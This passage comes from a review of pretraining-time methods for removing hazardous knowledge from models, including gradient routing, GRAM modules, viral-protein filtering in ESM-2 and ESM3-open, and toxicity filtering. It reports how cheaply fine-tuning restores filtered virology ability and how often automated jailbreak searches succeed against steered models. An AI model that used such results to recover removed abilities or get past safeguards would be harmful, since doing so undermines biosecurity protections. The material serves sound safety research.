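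The method was less precise on realistic material. In a model with 700 million parameters, the team routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology. Deleting the region raised the loss by 1.69 nats on biology papers and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. The team then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and tried to restore the virology with two relevant documents. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the biology papers but only 0.03 above it on web text. The model had lost some virology, but the team had tested this only against a very weak attacker, one with two documents.

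### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a stricter version in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). Language models process text through a stack of blocks. Each block has attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and feed-forward units, which process each position separately. The team reserved a few heads and units in every block for the forget domain and divided the training text into three groups.

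| Training text | Parameters used to predict | Parameters adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently labelled as forget domain | All | Reserved ones only |
| Confidently labelled as retain domain | General ones only, with the reserved ones set to zero | General ones only |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | All | All |

For plain gradient descent, the adjustment to parameter θⱼ is:

θⱼ ← θⱼ − η · mⱼ · ∂L/∂θⱼ

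Here η is the step size, L is the loss, and mⱼ is 0 for general parameters when the text belongs to the forget domain and 1 otherwise. The original method masked signals earlier in the calculation, which disturbed other updates and still let some forget text change general parameters. Training on retain text with the reserved parameters set to zero prepares the model to work without them. At the end, the developer sets them to zero permanently.

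Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled text leaks into the general parameters. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run, 20 per cent of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, had no label. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or 0.7 per cent. A filter that missed the same text would have 100 per cent leakage by definition. The leakage they measured fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but those models are tiny, and Spanish is easier to tell from English than weapons research is from medicine.

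A harder test used a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so the labelling errors occurred naturally. The test compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given loss on the remaining subjects, masking produced a higher loss on biology than either filter. Masking slowed general learning by 5 or 6 per cent.

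Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of further training after either masking or the strict filter, 85 million after the weak filter and 13 million after RMU. Masking therefore resisted tampering as well as the strict filter did, and it kept more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences. The evidence is limited to loss, since models of this size can't answer difficult biology questions with or without a filter.

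### One model with removable modules

Deleting reserved parameters produces one restricted model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), lets a developer switch several subjects on and off separately.

In each block, GRAM has a large core network for general knowledge and a small module for each sensitive subject. The output is the sum of the parts that are switched on:

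h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the core, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The labels on the training text determine which part of the network processes which token, whereas in many other modular designs the network learns this itself.

Training alternates between two kinds of batch (a batch is the group of texts processed before an adjustment):

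- On a core batch, the core makes the prediction and learns from it. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module joins in and learns too, so that the core gets used to working with or without modules. In the main experiment this happened with a probability of 0.2.
- On an auxiliary batch, such as virology papers, the core and the virology module predict together. The module always learns from the batch. The core learns from it only some of the time, with a probability of 0.5 in the main experiment.

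In a test on children's stories, raising the second probability from 0 to 1 improved performance on both the core subjects and the retained ones, but the model also kept more of what it was supposed to lose. To remove an ability after training, the developer sets the module's m to 0. Raising m from 0 gradually restores the ability without affecting the core.

### The compute ratio

Losses are hard to compare between subjects, because some text is more predictable than other text. Roland and colleagues therefore convert them into computation. They train an ordinary reference model on all the data, record how its loss on each subject falls, and fit a curve L(s) that gives the loss after s training steps. The compute ratio of a model M on a subject D is:

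CR(M, D) = L⁻¹(loss of M on D) / L⁻¹(final loss of the reference on D)

L⁻¹ maps a loss to the step at which the reference model reached it. Suppose the reference model trained for 100,000 steps and had a loss of 2.5 after 60,000. Another model that finishes with a loss of 2.5 has a compute ratio of 0.6. A developer wants a ratio near 1 on retained subjects and near 0 on removed ones. The 7,000-fold slowdown from token removal corresponds to a ratio of about 0.00014.

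The team first used the measure on Simple Stories, a collection of 2 million artificial children's stories sorted into 48 topics. They gave four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, their own modules. They compared this approach with MaxEnt, an unlearning method, and with data filtering, for which they trained one model on the core topics alone and four more on the core topics plus one extra topic each.

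| Method | Core topics | Retained topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came within a point or two of filtering in every column, which is inside the margin of error. Filtering does no better than GRAM's ratio of 0.77 on removed topics, because most of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens is ordinary English, which it learns from the other stories. The effect is easier to see in a sample from the paper, in which a boy wakes before dawn to a whirring noise outside. He finds a small glowing alien when the alien module is on, and tiny robots working in the fields when it is off.

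### Virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added 160 million tokens, split equally among virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering on core, retained and removed subjects. With the virology module fully on, the model reached a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology.

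The attack in this experiment was mild: the team fine-tuned each model on about 500,000 tokens from a removed subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used 300 million. This undid most of MaxEnt's effect but not GRAM's. GRAM therefore held up about as well as filtering and much better than unlearning, but the experiment doesn't show how much fine-tuning a determined attacker would need.

A simpler method matched GRAM on most measures. It trains a model on core data only, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each subject with LoRA, a common technique for fine-tuning with little compute. GRAM did better when several subjects were turned on at once, since its performance stayed constant while the add-ons interfered with each other.

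GRAM also removed subjects better than filtering and LoRA when labels were incomplete. In a test with 400 million parameters, the team withheld half of the labels. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as core text, while all of GRAM's modules could learn from it. The compute ratio on removed subjects, where lower is better, was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for the other two. GRAM did slightly worse than filtering on core text, scoring 0.96 against 0.99. Absorption probably explains the better removal, though the team hasn't confirmed it. Real classifiers also tend to miss unusual documents, and absorption may work less well on those than on a random half.

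The team repeated the main comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology as the retained subject. As the models grew, filtered models fell further behind the reference on removed subjects but stayed close to it elsewhere, and GRAM followed the same pattern. The team suspects that small models mostly learn general language, which transfers to any subject, while larger ones also learn specialised facts that a filtered model has no other way to learn. The trend is encouraging, but the team ran each method only once at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM performed unexpectedly well on retained material, which the team attributes to a change in its training procedure. Resistance to retraining also appeared to improve with size, partly because the attack stayed the same while the models and their training data grew.

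### Different abilities for different users

With ordinary filtering, a developer who removes virology takes it away from vaccine researchers as well as from attackers. With modules, a company could offer the public a model without virology and switch the virology module on for approved laboratories. Roland and colleagues call each version's set of abilities a capability profile.

Their experiment had five profiles, one with the core alone and four that each added one subject. Filtering needs a separate training run for each profile and GRAM needs one run for all five, so GRAM cuts the training computation to a fifth. The four modules can be combined in 16 ways, which would take 16 runs with filtering. The saving would be smaller for a company that wanted only a public version and an expert one. It could train a filtered model and then continue training a copy on the removed text, which Rathi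 and Radford expect to be reasonably efficient for a developer. LoRA add-ons also cut the training computation to a fifth, and engineers are more familiar with them than with GRAM.

Profiles would reduce the harm of removal to legitimate users, but they would not resolve the dual-use problem. The developer would have to decide who may use the model's knowledge of virology, rather than whether the model should have that knowledge.

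That decision needs reliable labels. Dangerous material that ends up in the core reaches every user, while ordinary biology that ends up in the module leaves a medical student without special access with a worse model. GRAM and selective masking tolerate missing labels better than filters do, but no labelling scheme can separate two abilities that depend on the same knowledge.

It also needs a way to vet users. Someone has to check that applicants work at a real laboratory and have a good reason to ask, and even then accounts can be stolen or shared. Strict checks would exclude some people with legitimate needs, such as researchers at small or little-known institutions. These experiments can't measure how often such a system would make mistakes, and those mistakes could matter more than a few points of compute ratio.

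The complete model also needs better protection than a filtered one, because a thief who copies GRAM with all its modules can switch them on instead of having to find the missing text and retrain, as a filtered model would require. A company could delete the modules before releasing the parameters to the public, and the restricted model should then resist tampering about as well as a filtered one. But researchers who download that version would not have the virology knowledge either.

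Two technical problems remain even if the labels, the vetting and the security all work. Shilov and colleagues expect models with deleted knowledge to be as vulnerable as filtered ones when a user supplies hazardous facts in the prompt. Roland and colleagues tested only base models, so they don't know whether post-training would preserve the separation between core and modules. Commercial assistants go through extensive post-training before release, so a company would have to repeat the removal tests on the finished product.

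## How well does filtering work in models built for biology?

Many biologists use models trained only on protein or DNA sequences, and developers usually release the weights of these models openly. Filtering is easier here than in ordinary text because public databases record which organism each sequence came from. A developer who wants to remove viral sequences can look up the label instead of training a classifier to guess it. In the most detailed experiment so far, filtering lowered performance on viral proteins and did almost no damage elsewhere. However, restoring the lost performance cost less than $100.

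### What a protein language model learns

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 common types. *ESM3*, in which the company EvolutionaryScale introduces its protein model, describes the usual training method. A program hides some letters, and the model predicts them from the rest. Proteins that don't work tend to disappear as species evolve, so the surviving sequences contain information about which combinations work.

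A trained model can therefore estimate the effect of a mutation without any laboratory data. The program hides one position and compares two probabilities:

score = ln p(new amino acid) − ln p(original amino acid)

If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.4 and the new one 0.02, the score is ln(0.02 / 0.4), or about −3. A score that low suggests the mutation damages the protein.

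Public health researchers use such models to watch for dangerous variants of a virus. EvolutionaryScale reports that the companies BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted an earlier ESM model to Covid spike proteins and flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. *A protein language model for exploring viral fitness landscapes* (2025) describes CoVFit, a version of the open model ESM-2 that predicts how well a variant will spread from its spike protein alone. But a prediction that a health agency uses as a warning could also help someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous. Shakhnovich and Esvelt make the same point about using these models to speed up vaccine and drug discovery. A developer filtering text can at least try to remove the weapons papers and keep the vaccine papers, but here both uses depend on the same prediction about the same protein.

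### Removing viruses from ESM-2

Aaron Maiwald and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* in October 2026. They pretrained 23 models with the same design as ESM-2, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each model processed about 315 billion tokens (one token is one amino acid) from UniRef50, a public collection of nearly 50 million protein sequences.

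The team compared models trained on unfiltered data with models trained on data screened by one of four filters. Each filter removes everything that the narrower ones remove.

| Filter | Proteins removed | Number of sequences | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 0 | All viral proteins, and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| Tier 1 | All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
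| Tier 2 | Virus families that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Tier 3 | Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

Maiwald and colleagues tested the models in three ways. First, they measured the loss on hidden amino acids in proteins that the models had not seen. Second, they compared the models' mutation scores with laboratory measurements from 217 experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins. For this they used Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the model ranks the mutations in the same order as the laboratory did and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Third, they tested whether the models could identify amino acids that are far apart in the chain but touch when the protein folds.

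The tier 1 filter had these effects on viral proteins:

| Parameters | Rise in loss (nats) | Change in mutation correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

The changes in correlation are statistically significant only at the two largest model sizes. On the folding test, filtering lowered the share of correct predictions for viral proteins by 1.6 percentage points in the model with 150 million parameters and by 2.8 points in the model with 3 billion.

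Filtering hardly affected performance on non-viral proteins. The filtered models' loss on these proteins stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered models' at every size, and the filtered models did slightly better on their folding at three of the five sizes. Viral sequences make up less than 1 per cent of the data, and the models evidently learn little from them about non-viral proteins.

Stricter filtering brought diminishing returns. In models with 650 million parameters, tier 0 removed 42 times as many sequences as tier 3, but the resulting increase in loss on viral proteins was only 1.6 times as large. About four-fifths of the sequences tier 0 removed were not viral, yet it did not noticeably worsen the loss on non-viral proteins.

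### Why larger models lose more

Filtered models don't get worse at viral proteins as they grow. They improve, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. Between the smallest and the largest size, the unfiltered models' correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 and the tier 1 models' by 0.071. The filtered models therefore captured

0.071 / 0.196 ≈ 36%

of the gain from scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 60 per cent. On non-viral proteins they captured 99 per cent.

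Larger models may lose more from filtering because they also learn specialised details, as Roland and colleagues suggested for text. In this case, the details would be the peculiarities of single virus families. The effect also grew during training. At 650 million parameters, the tier 0 filter raised viral loss by 0.058 nats early in training and by 0.147 nats at the end. Maiwald and colleagues trained their models for less than a third as many steps as ESM-2, so filtering might have a larger effect on a fully trained model.

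Among the biology models, larger filtered models still performed better on the removed subject than smaller filtered ones, a question the language experiments had left open. The widening gap alone therefore makes the filter look more protective than it is.

### One family accounts for most of the effect

These averages combine very different results for different viruses. In the largest tier 1 model, the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5 per cent of the total rise in viral loss, counting only families with at least 20 test sequences.

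The mutation test has the same problem. The correlation fell by 0.342 on the six retrovirus experiments, and retroviruses are the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of any fall. It fell by 0.294 on three experiments with flaviviruses, the family that includes dengue and Zika, but with so few experiments the true change could be zero. On nine experiments with the influenza family, it fell by only 0.018. Without the retroviruses, the average fall is about 0.07 instead of 0.124.

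Filtering can only remove what a model would otherwise have learned, and the unfiltered models predicted retroviruses best. At 3 billion parameters, their loss was 1.05 nats on retroviruses and 1.64 on the next best family. Filtering tended to reduce performance more on families that the unfiltered model predicted better. Models of this kind are generally weak on viruses. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, found that ESM models place viral proteins between the cellular proteins they predict well and random strings of letters, and that increasing model size improves performance on some viral families more than others.

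The filter had its largest effect on viruses other than the ones governments worry about most. The team tested separately on pathogens that appear on export-control lists or on the US list of select agents, which are organisms and toxins under special legal controls. At 650 million parameters, the tier 1 filter raised the loss by 0.070 nats on these pathogens and by 0.008 on influenza A. It raised the loss by 0.361 on other viruses that infect humans, a group dominated by retroviruses. A filter could still have a larger effect on influenza in a model that predicted influenza proteins well, because that model would have more performance to lose. ESM-2 does worse on viral proteins than several other protein models. But the average effect across viruses doesn't show the effect on any particular virus, and nobody has yet worked out how a change in loss or correlation translates into a risk of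 harm.

### What it costs to restore the lost performance

Maiwald and colleagues measured how much further training on the removed sequences it took to bring a filtered model back to the level of the unfiltered one. Restoring the largest model's loss was the most expensive case, taking 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or $47 to $79 at $4 an hour. Restoring its average mutation correlation cost roughly $16 to $23 at the same hourly rate. For the two smallest models, the computing cost less than 15 cents. The averages recovered fully, though some individual experiments stayed below the unfiltered level.

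Retroviruses don't explain why so little retraining was needed. When the team left them out of the retraining data, performance on the other viruses recovered after a similar amount of retraining.

Retraining made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, the loss on these proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, which is more than the increase from filtering but far too little to deter anyone who wanted the viral ability.

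In dollars, this barrier is about as low as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, where Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a single retraining run costs about $50. But the protein models caught up with the unfiltered ones, while the language models in that study did not. Suitable data is also easier to find for protein models, because most viral protein sequences are already in public databases. The team therefore excluded the cost of finding them from its estimate.

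Retraining costs more for larger models, and the team suggests that the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. Larger models learned more from each step of retraining, but they had so much more to regain that they needed more retraining as a share of pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as their language models grew. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the cost of retraining the biology models grew about as fast as the parameter count. If that continued, restoring a model with 98 billion parameters, the size of the largest ESM3, would cost a few thousand dollars. This projection is weak because it rests on only two model sizes, and even a few thousand dollars would not stop a small laboratory.

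These figures come from one kind of model, with one training run for each combination of size and filter. The team tried only one way of undoing the filter, and others may take less work. Some other protein models look up related sequences whenever they make a prediction. Filtering may be less effective for those, much as it did not stop language models from using facts in the prompt.

### The exclusions in ESM3-open and Evo 2

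Two well-known open models had viral data filtered out before release. One is ESM3-open, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from EvolutionaryScale that covers the structure and function of proteins as well as their sequence. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) report removing 10.6 million sequences that resembled viral proteins or proteins from organisms on the US select agent list. They also deleted 9,462 of the model's 68,103 prompt keywords so that users could not request a protein by naming a function linked to viruses or toxins.

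Hayes and colleagues trained a second model with the same amount of computation and no filter, which makes the effect measurable:

| Test | Unfiltered | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation correlation, viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Mutation correlation, other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Accuracy of predicted structure, viral proteins (maximum 1) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

A correlation of 0.17 is no better than that of BLOSUM62, a fixed table of how readily one amino acid replaces another in proteins generally. Hayes and colleagues conclude that ESM3-open contains essentially no information about how the tested viral families evolved. But the model kept most of its ability to predict the shapes of viral proteins, so their conclusion holds for mutations and not for viral proteins in general. The fall of 0.11 fits the later ESM-2 results, lying between the falls for the models with 650 million and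 3 billion parameters.

Arc Institute's announcement of the DNA model Evo 2, *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), reports that the training data contained 9.3 trillion nucleotides (the letters of DNA and RNA) but excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. The data did include phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Arc Institute claims the model gives no productive answers about the excluded pathogens, but the announcement contains no measurements to support this.

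Nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so the size of filtering's effect on its abilities is unknown. Maiwald and colleagues cite a study in which further training on excluded genomes improved some of the model's dual-use abilities, but without an unfiltered version, the study could not show how much of the lost ability came back.

### What virologists lose

A biologist who studies human enzymes or soil bacteria can use a filtered model without noticing a difference, but for a virologist the model may be no better than a substitution table at judging mutations. A bigger model would not make up the difference. *ViroBench* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 66 DNA and RNA models on viral tasks, and the variety of species in the pretraining data mattered more than the number of parameters. A small model that the team trained on more diverse data did 67.5 per cent better than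 the original version.

Filtering reduces a model's plasticity for viral work, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't fully repair the damage. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest models further on laboratory measurements of mutations, some in viral proteins, as a vaccine researcher might. On new viral experiments, the tier 0 model scored 0.063 lower than the unfiltered one, while a model that was first trained on the missing sequences matched it.

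A virologist or an attacker with some skill in machine learning can spend $80 to restore what the filter removed. The filter mainly stops people without that skill, including many virologists.

A narrower filter would affect fewer researchers. At 650 million parameters, the tier 2 and tier 3 filters mostly affected the viral families they removed, so a phage researcher would lose little under tier 3. A veterinary researcher could still lose a great deal, because tier 3 removes whole families, including viruses that infect only animals. Another option is to train a separate virus model on data that includes few dangerous viruses. *Protein Set Transformer* describes one such model and judges its biosecurity risk to be low, partly because only 0.2 per cent of its training viruses infect humans. Such a model is more useful for studying viruses in the environment than for designing vaccines.

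Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or the data. Vetted users could then get a complete model, as with the capability profiles proposed for language models. The team finds data controls promising because its models became good at a viral family only when trained on that family. But the existing sequences are public, so controls could cover only new data, and virologists would have to apply for sequences of a kind they can now download freely.

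## What does a model lose when offensive text is removed?

Developers were filtering obscenity and abuse out of training data years before anyone tried to filter out virology. Models pretrained on less abuse write less of it. But filters for offensive language have also removed a lot of harmless text, much of it by or about minorities, and they can make models worse at recognising abuse. One experiment with small models suggests that including some abusive text in pretraining can make the finished model less abusive, provided the developer corrects its behaviour afterwards.

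### What early filters discarded

The team that built C4, a widely used collection of English web pages, dropped every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, which was originally made to filter a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined a sample of 100,000 discarded pages and found that only 31 per cent belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The list removed 42 per cent of the pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. These shares are approximate because software trained on tweets guessed the dialects. The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mention sexual orientation, including some about same-sex marriage.

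Classifiers seem to remove less inoffensive text than word lists do. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to web pages from 2024 and counted how many sentences naming real people each one removed. The C4 word list removed 4.2 per cent of the sentences about Western women and 2.3 per cent of those about Western men. Three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1 per cent of the sentences about every group, although two of them removed three or four times as large a share for Western women as for Western men.

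OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* had reported a similar imbalance in image data in 2022. Filters for violent and sexual pictures reduced the frequency of "woman" in the remaining captions by 14 per cent and that of "man" by 6 per cent. Given the prompt "a ceo", a test model trained on the unfiltered data produced more men than women, while one trained on the filtered data produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised settings more often than men, and that the classifiers used for filtering might be biased.

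The company's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. A second classifier estimated the probability p that an image came from the unfiltered collection and not the filtered one, and each image got the weight

w = p / (1 − p)

An image with a p of 0.8 therefore counted four times. This brought the changes for both words to within about 1 per cent of zero. Reweighting can correct the proportions, but it can't restore the variety lost with the discarded pictures. OpenAI had removed about 5 per cent of its data, most of it harmless, because it thought teaching a model something later would be much easier than making it forget something it had learned.

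More recent work on images supports filtering, at least by the usual measures. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures. When the collection contained no unsafe pictures, 16.6 per cent of the generator's output was unsafe, compared with 26.4 per cent when 9.6 per cent of the collection was unsafe. The difference appeared only with prompts intended to produce unsafe pictures. Filtering did not measurably worsen three standard scores, which cover realism, fit to the caption and human preference. But none is designed to detect a change in who appears in the pictures, so they could easily miss the effect that OpenAI found.

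### What toxicity filters cost language models

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured what language models lose when toxic text is removed. They pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of data. To filter for toxicity, they scored documents with Perspective, a tool that rates text from 0 to 1 for profanity, insults and threats, and removed those above various thresholds. They then fine-tuned each model for the test tasks.

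Models trained on heavily filtered data wrote the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxicity. The strictest toxicity filter kept 61 per cent of C4 and lowered the average score by 2.7 per cent on questions unrelated to toxicity. Longpre and colleagues point out that the loss may simply come from having less text. The amount of text can't be the only factor, because a filter for low-quality pages that kept 73 per cent of C4 raised the average by 1.2 per cent, while a toxicity filter that kept 76 per cent lowered it by 2 per cent. However, low-quality pages may be unusually easy to do without.

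The team also tried removing the least toxic 8 per cent of documents instead. This raised the question-answering average by 1.7 per cent, and the models trained this way were the best at recognising toxicity. Toxic documents may be useful partly because they include text from books, which were more profane and sexually explicit than the other sources the team examined but also scored well for quality. Removing that text might harm a model meant to write fiction more than a question-answering test would show.

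### Why a model might need bad examples

Li, Chen and colleagues argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) that developers should judge pretraining data by how the model behaves after post-training. Earlier studies had found that post-training bypasses a model's ability to write abuse without deleting it. Li and Chen's team suggests that if the ability survives anyway, it may be better for the model to represent toxicity clearly, so that a developer can find and suppress it.

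The argument depends on how a network stores concepts. Its internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space those numbers describe. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

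Each v is an arrow of length 1, so E is 0 when the arrow is at right angles to all the others and 1 when it lies along the same line as one of them.

Suppose a model has only two concepts, hostility and politics, and their directions are 37 degrees apart. The overlap is cos 37°, or about 0.8, so a developer who pushes the model's activity 10 units away from hostility also pushes it 8 units away from politics. The model may then lose track of an ordinary political discussion. If the directions are 78 degrees apart, the overlap is about 0.2 and the same push moves politics by only 2 units, so the developer can push harder before the side effects become serious.

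Li and colleagues hypothesize that a concept that is rare in the training data ends up more entangled. They tested this in a tiny network that had to fit 12 artificial features into four dimensions. Features with little training data were the most entangled, and adding data reduced their entanglement towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

### Pretraining on 4chan

For a more realistic test, the team pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on C4 and on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and obscene messages. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan posts in steps of 5 per cent, up to 25 per cent of the mixture. The mixtures ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the team trained two models on each.

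General ability hardly changed with the amount of 4chan data, and the average over eight benchmarks was 51 or 52 per cent for every mixture. Among models trained on the same total number of tokens, MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2 per cent without 4chan to 32.8 per cent when 4chan made up 20 per cent of the data, then fell to 31.4 per cent when it made up 25 per cent. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on MMLU, so these models are too weak to show much benefit or damage.

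Li and colleagues tested how clearly the models represented toxicity by training a probe on each attention head. Each probe was a simple classifier that used the head's activity to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model with 25 per cent 4chan data than in the one with none. The number of heads with highly accurate probes also rose, which matters more because the team's method of suppressing toxicity uses only the best 30 of the model's 384 heads. These results support the entanglement explanation only indirectly, because the team measured entanglement itself only in the tiny network and a probe can become more accurate for other reasons.

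The suppression method, called steering, shifts the activity of the chosen heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes, with a strength the developer can set. Li and colleagues gave the models 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, which concerns minority groups, and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, which consists of sentence openings likely to lead to abuse. Perspective scored the continuations, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column of the table gives the loss on ordinary web text, where a rise means that steering has damaged the model's general language ability.

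| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

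Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic when both were steered at the same strength, whatever that strength was. The steered models did best on ToxiGen when 4chan made up 10 per cent of the training data. Larger shares made them more toxic again, though still less toxic than the steered clean model.

Strong steering gave the 10 per cent model the lowest toxicity scores, but it also raised the model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so the probability it typically gave to the correct next token fell by almost half. It is fairer to compare models with similar losses, such as the 10 per cent model with medium steering (2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (2.88). Of these two, the model with 4chan data is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against 13.33).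 Its advantage is clearest with weak steering, where it was much less toxic on ToxiGen and its loss barely rose.

Li and colleagues saw the benefit with DPO as well as with steering. DPO is a common form of post-training that uses pairs of better and worse answers. After DPO, the clean model scored 38.86 on ToxiGen and the 10 per cent model scored 27.45, with almost the same loss. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers produced a much smaller difference, 39.27 against 37.62.

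The team also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, using a program that searches for wording that gets past a model's safeguards. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 46 per cent of requests for the clean model and 38.5 per cent for the model with 4chan data. The gap is 15 requests, which could be chance. Strong steering also damaged the 4chan model's language more, and a model that writes less coherently may fail to give a harmful answer for that reason alone.

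Li and colleagues used only one forum, one size of small model and about 20 billion tokens, and no independent team appears to have repeated the work. Their experiment therefore doesn't settle whether developers should filter toxic text, though they describe it as a definitive answer. They themselves recommend finding the right share of toxic text by experiment. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) provides evidence for the opposite approach. It describes a method that estimates which training tokens contribute most to toxic output and suppresses their influence during training. It reports up to 10 times less toxicity than in an uncensored model and up to 3 times less than with methods such as DPO. Comparing the two approaches on the same model would be more informative than either result alone.

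### Offensive style and dangerous information

Li and colleagues' result is about a way of writing, so it doesn't show that a developer should also keep weapons papers in the corpus. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can switch steering off. The 10 per cent model would then write more abuse than the clean model. That abuse can do real harm, especially in large volumes, but people already know how to write insults. A model pretrained on weapons research might give the same person information they could not have found or understood alone.

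In the biology experiments, a little fine-tuning undid circuit breaking, which suppresses dangerous knowledge after the model has learned it, but did not undo filtering. Filtering was less reliable against toxicity. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked models that other researchers had pretrained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, those models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. The team speculates that bad examples can help a model avoid toxicity and other general tendencies that don't require precise knowledge, but that the same doesn't hold for scientific facts. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) takes the same position as Li and colleagues on toxic text but still leaves a role for filtering specific technical subjects.

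Rathi and Radford argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that toxicity is also harder to recognise than health questions. Unfamiliar words probably helped their token-filtered models learn to refuse health questions, but abuse is often made of ordinary words. A model pretrained on clean text has seen those words, though rarely in an abusive context, so it can't rely on unfamiliar words to recognise abuse.

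Some documents contain both kinds of harm, such as an extremist's post that combines racial abuse with instructions for an attack. A developer could remove the instructions and keep the abuse as an example of what to avoid. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) takes nearly the reverse approach to 4chan conversations, using a language model to rewrite them without the abuse while keeping any useful facts. If Li and colleagues are right, this rewriting also removes the examples that make toxicity easier to suppress later.

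## Can harmful text be kept and labelled instead?

A developer can also leave abusive text in the corpus and label it as abusive. The model still learns what such text looks like, which the experiment with 4chan posts suggests can be useful. But it learns to connect that text with a label that the developer can avoid later. Since 2023, researchers have tested several versions of this, from one marker in front of each sentence to a separate input with hundreds of controls. In their tests, these models were usually much harder to push into unwanted output with a hostile prompt. They did worse against attackers who could change the model itself.

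### A marker on every sentence

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared standard next-token prediction with five objectives that take account of the quality of the text. They wanted less toxic language, less personal information such as phone numbers, and less Python code that breaks the language's style guide. For each of these, an automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text. The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. The five objectives use the scores as follows:

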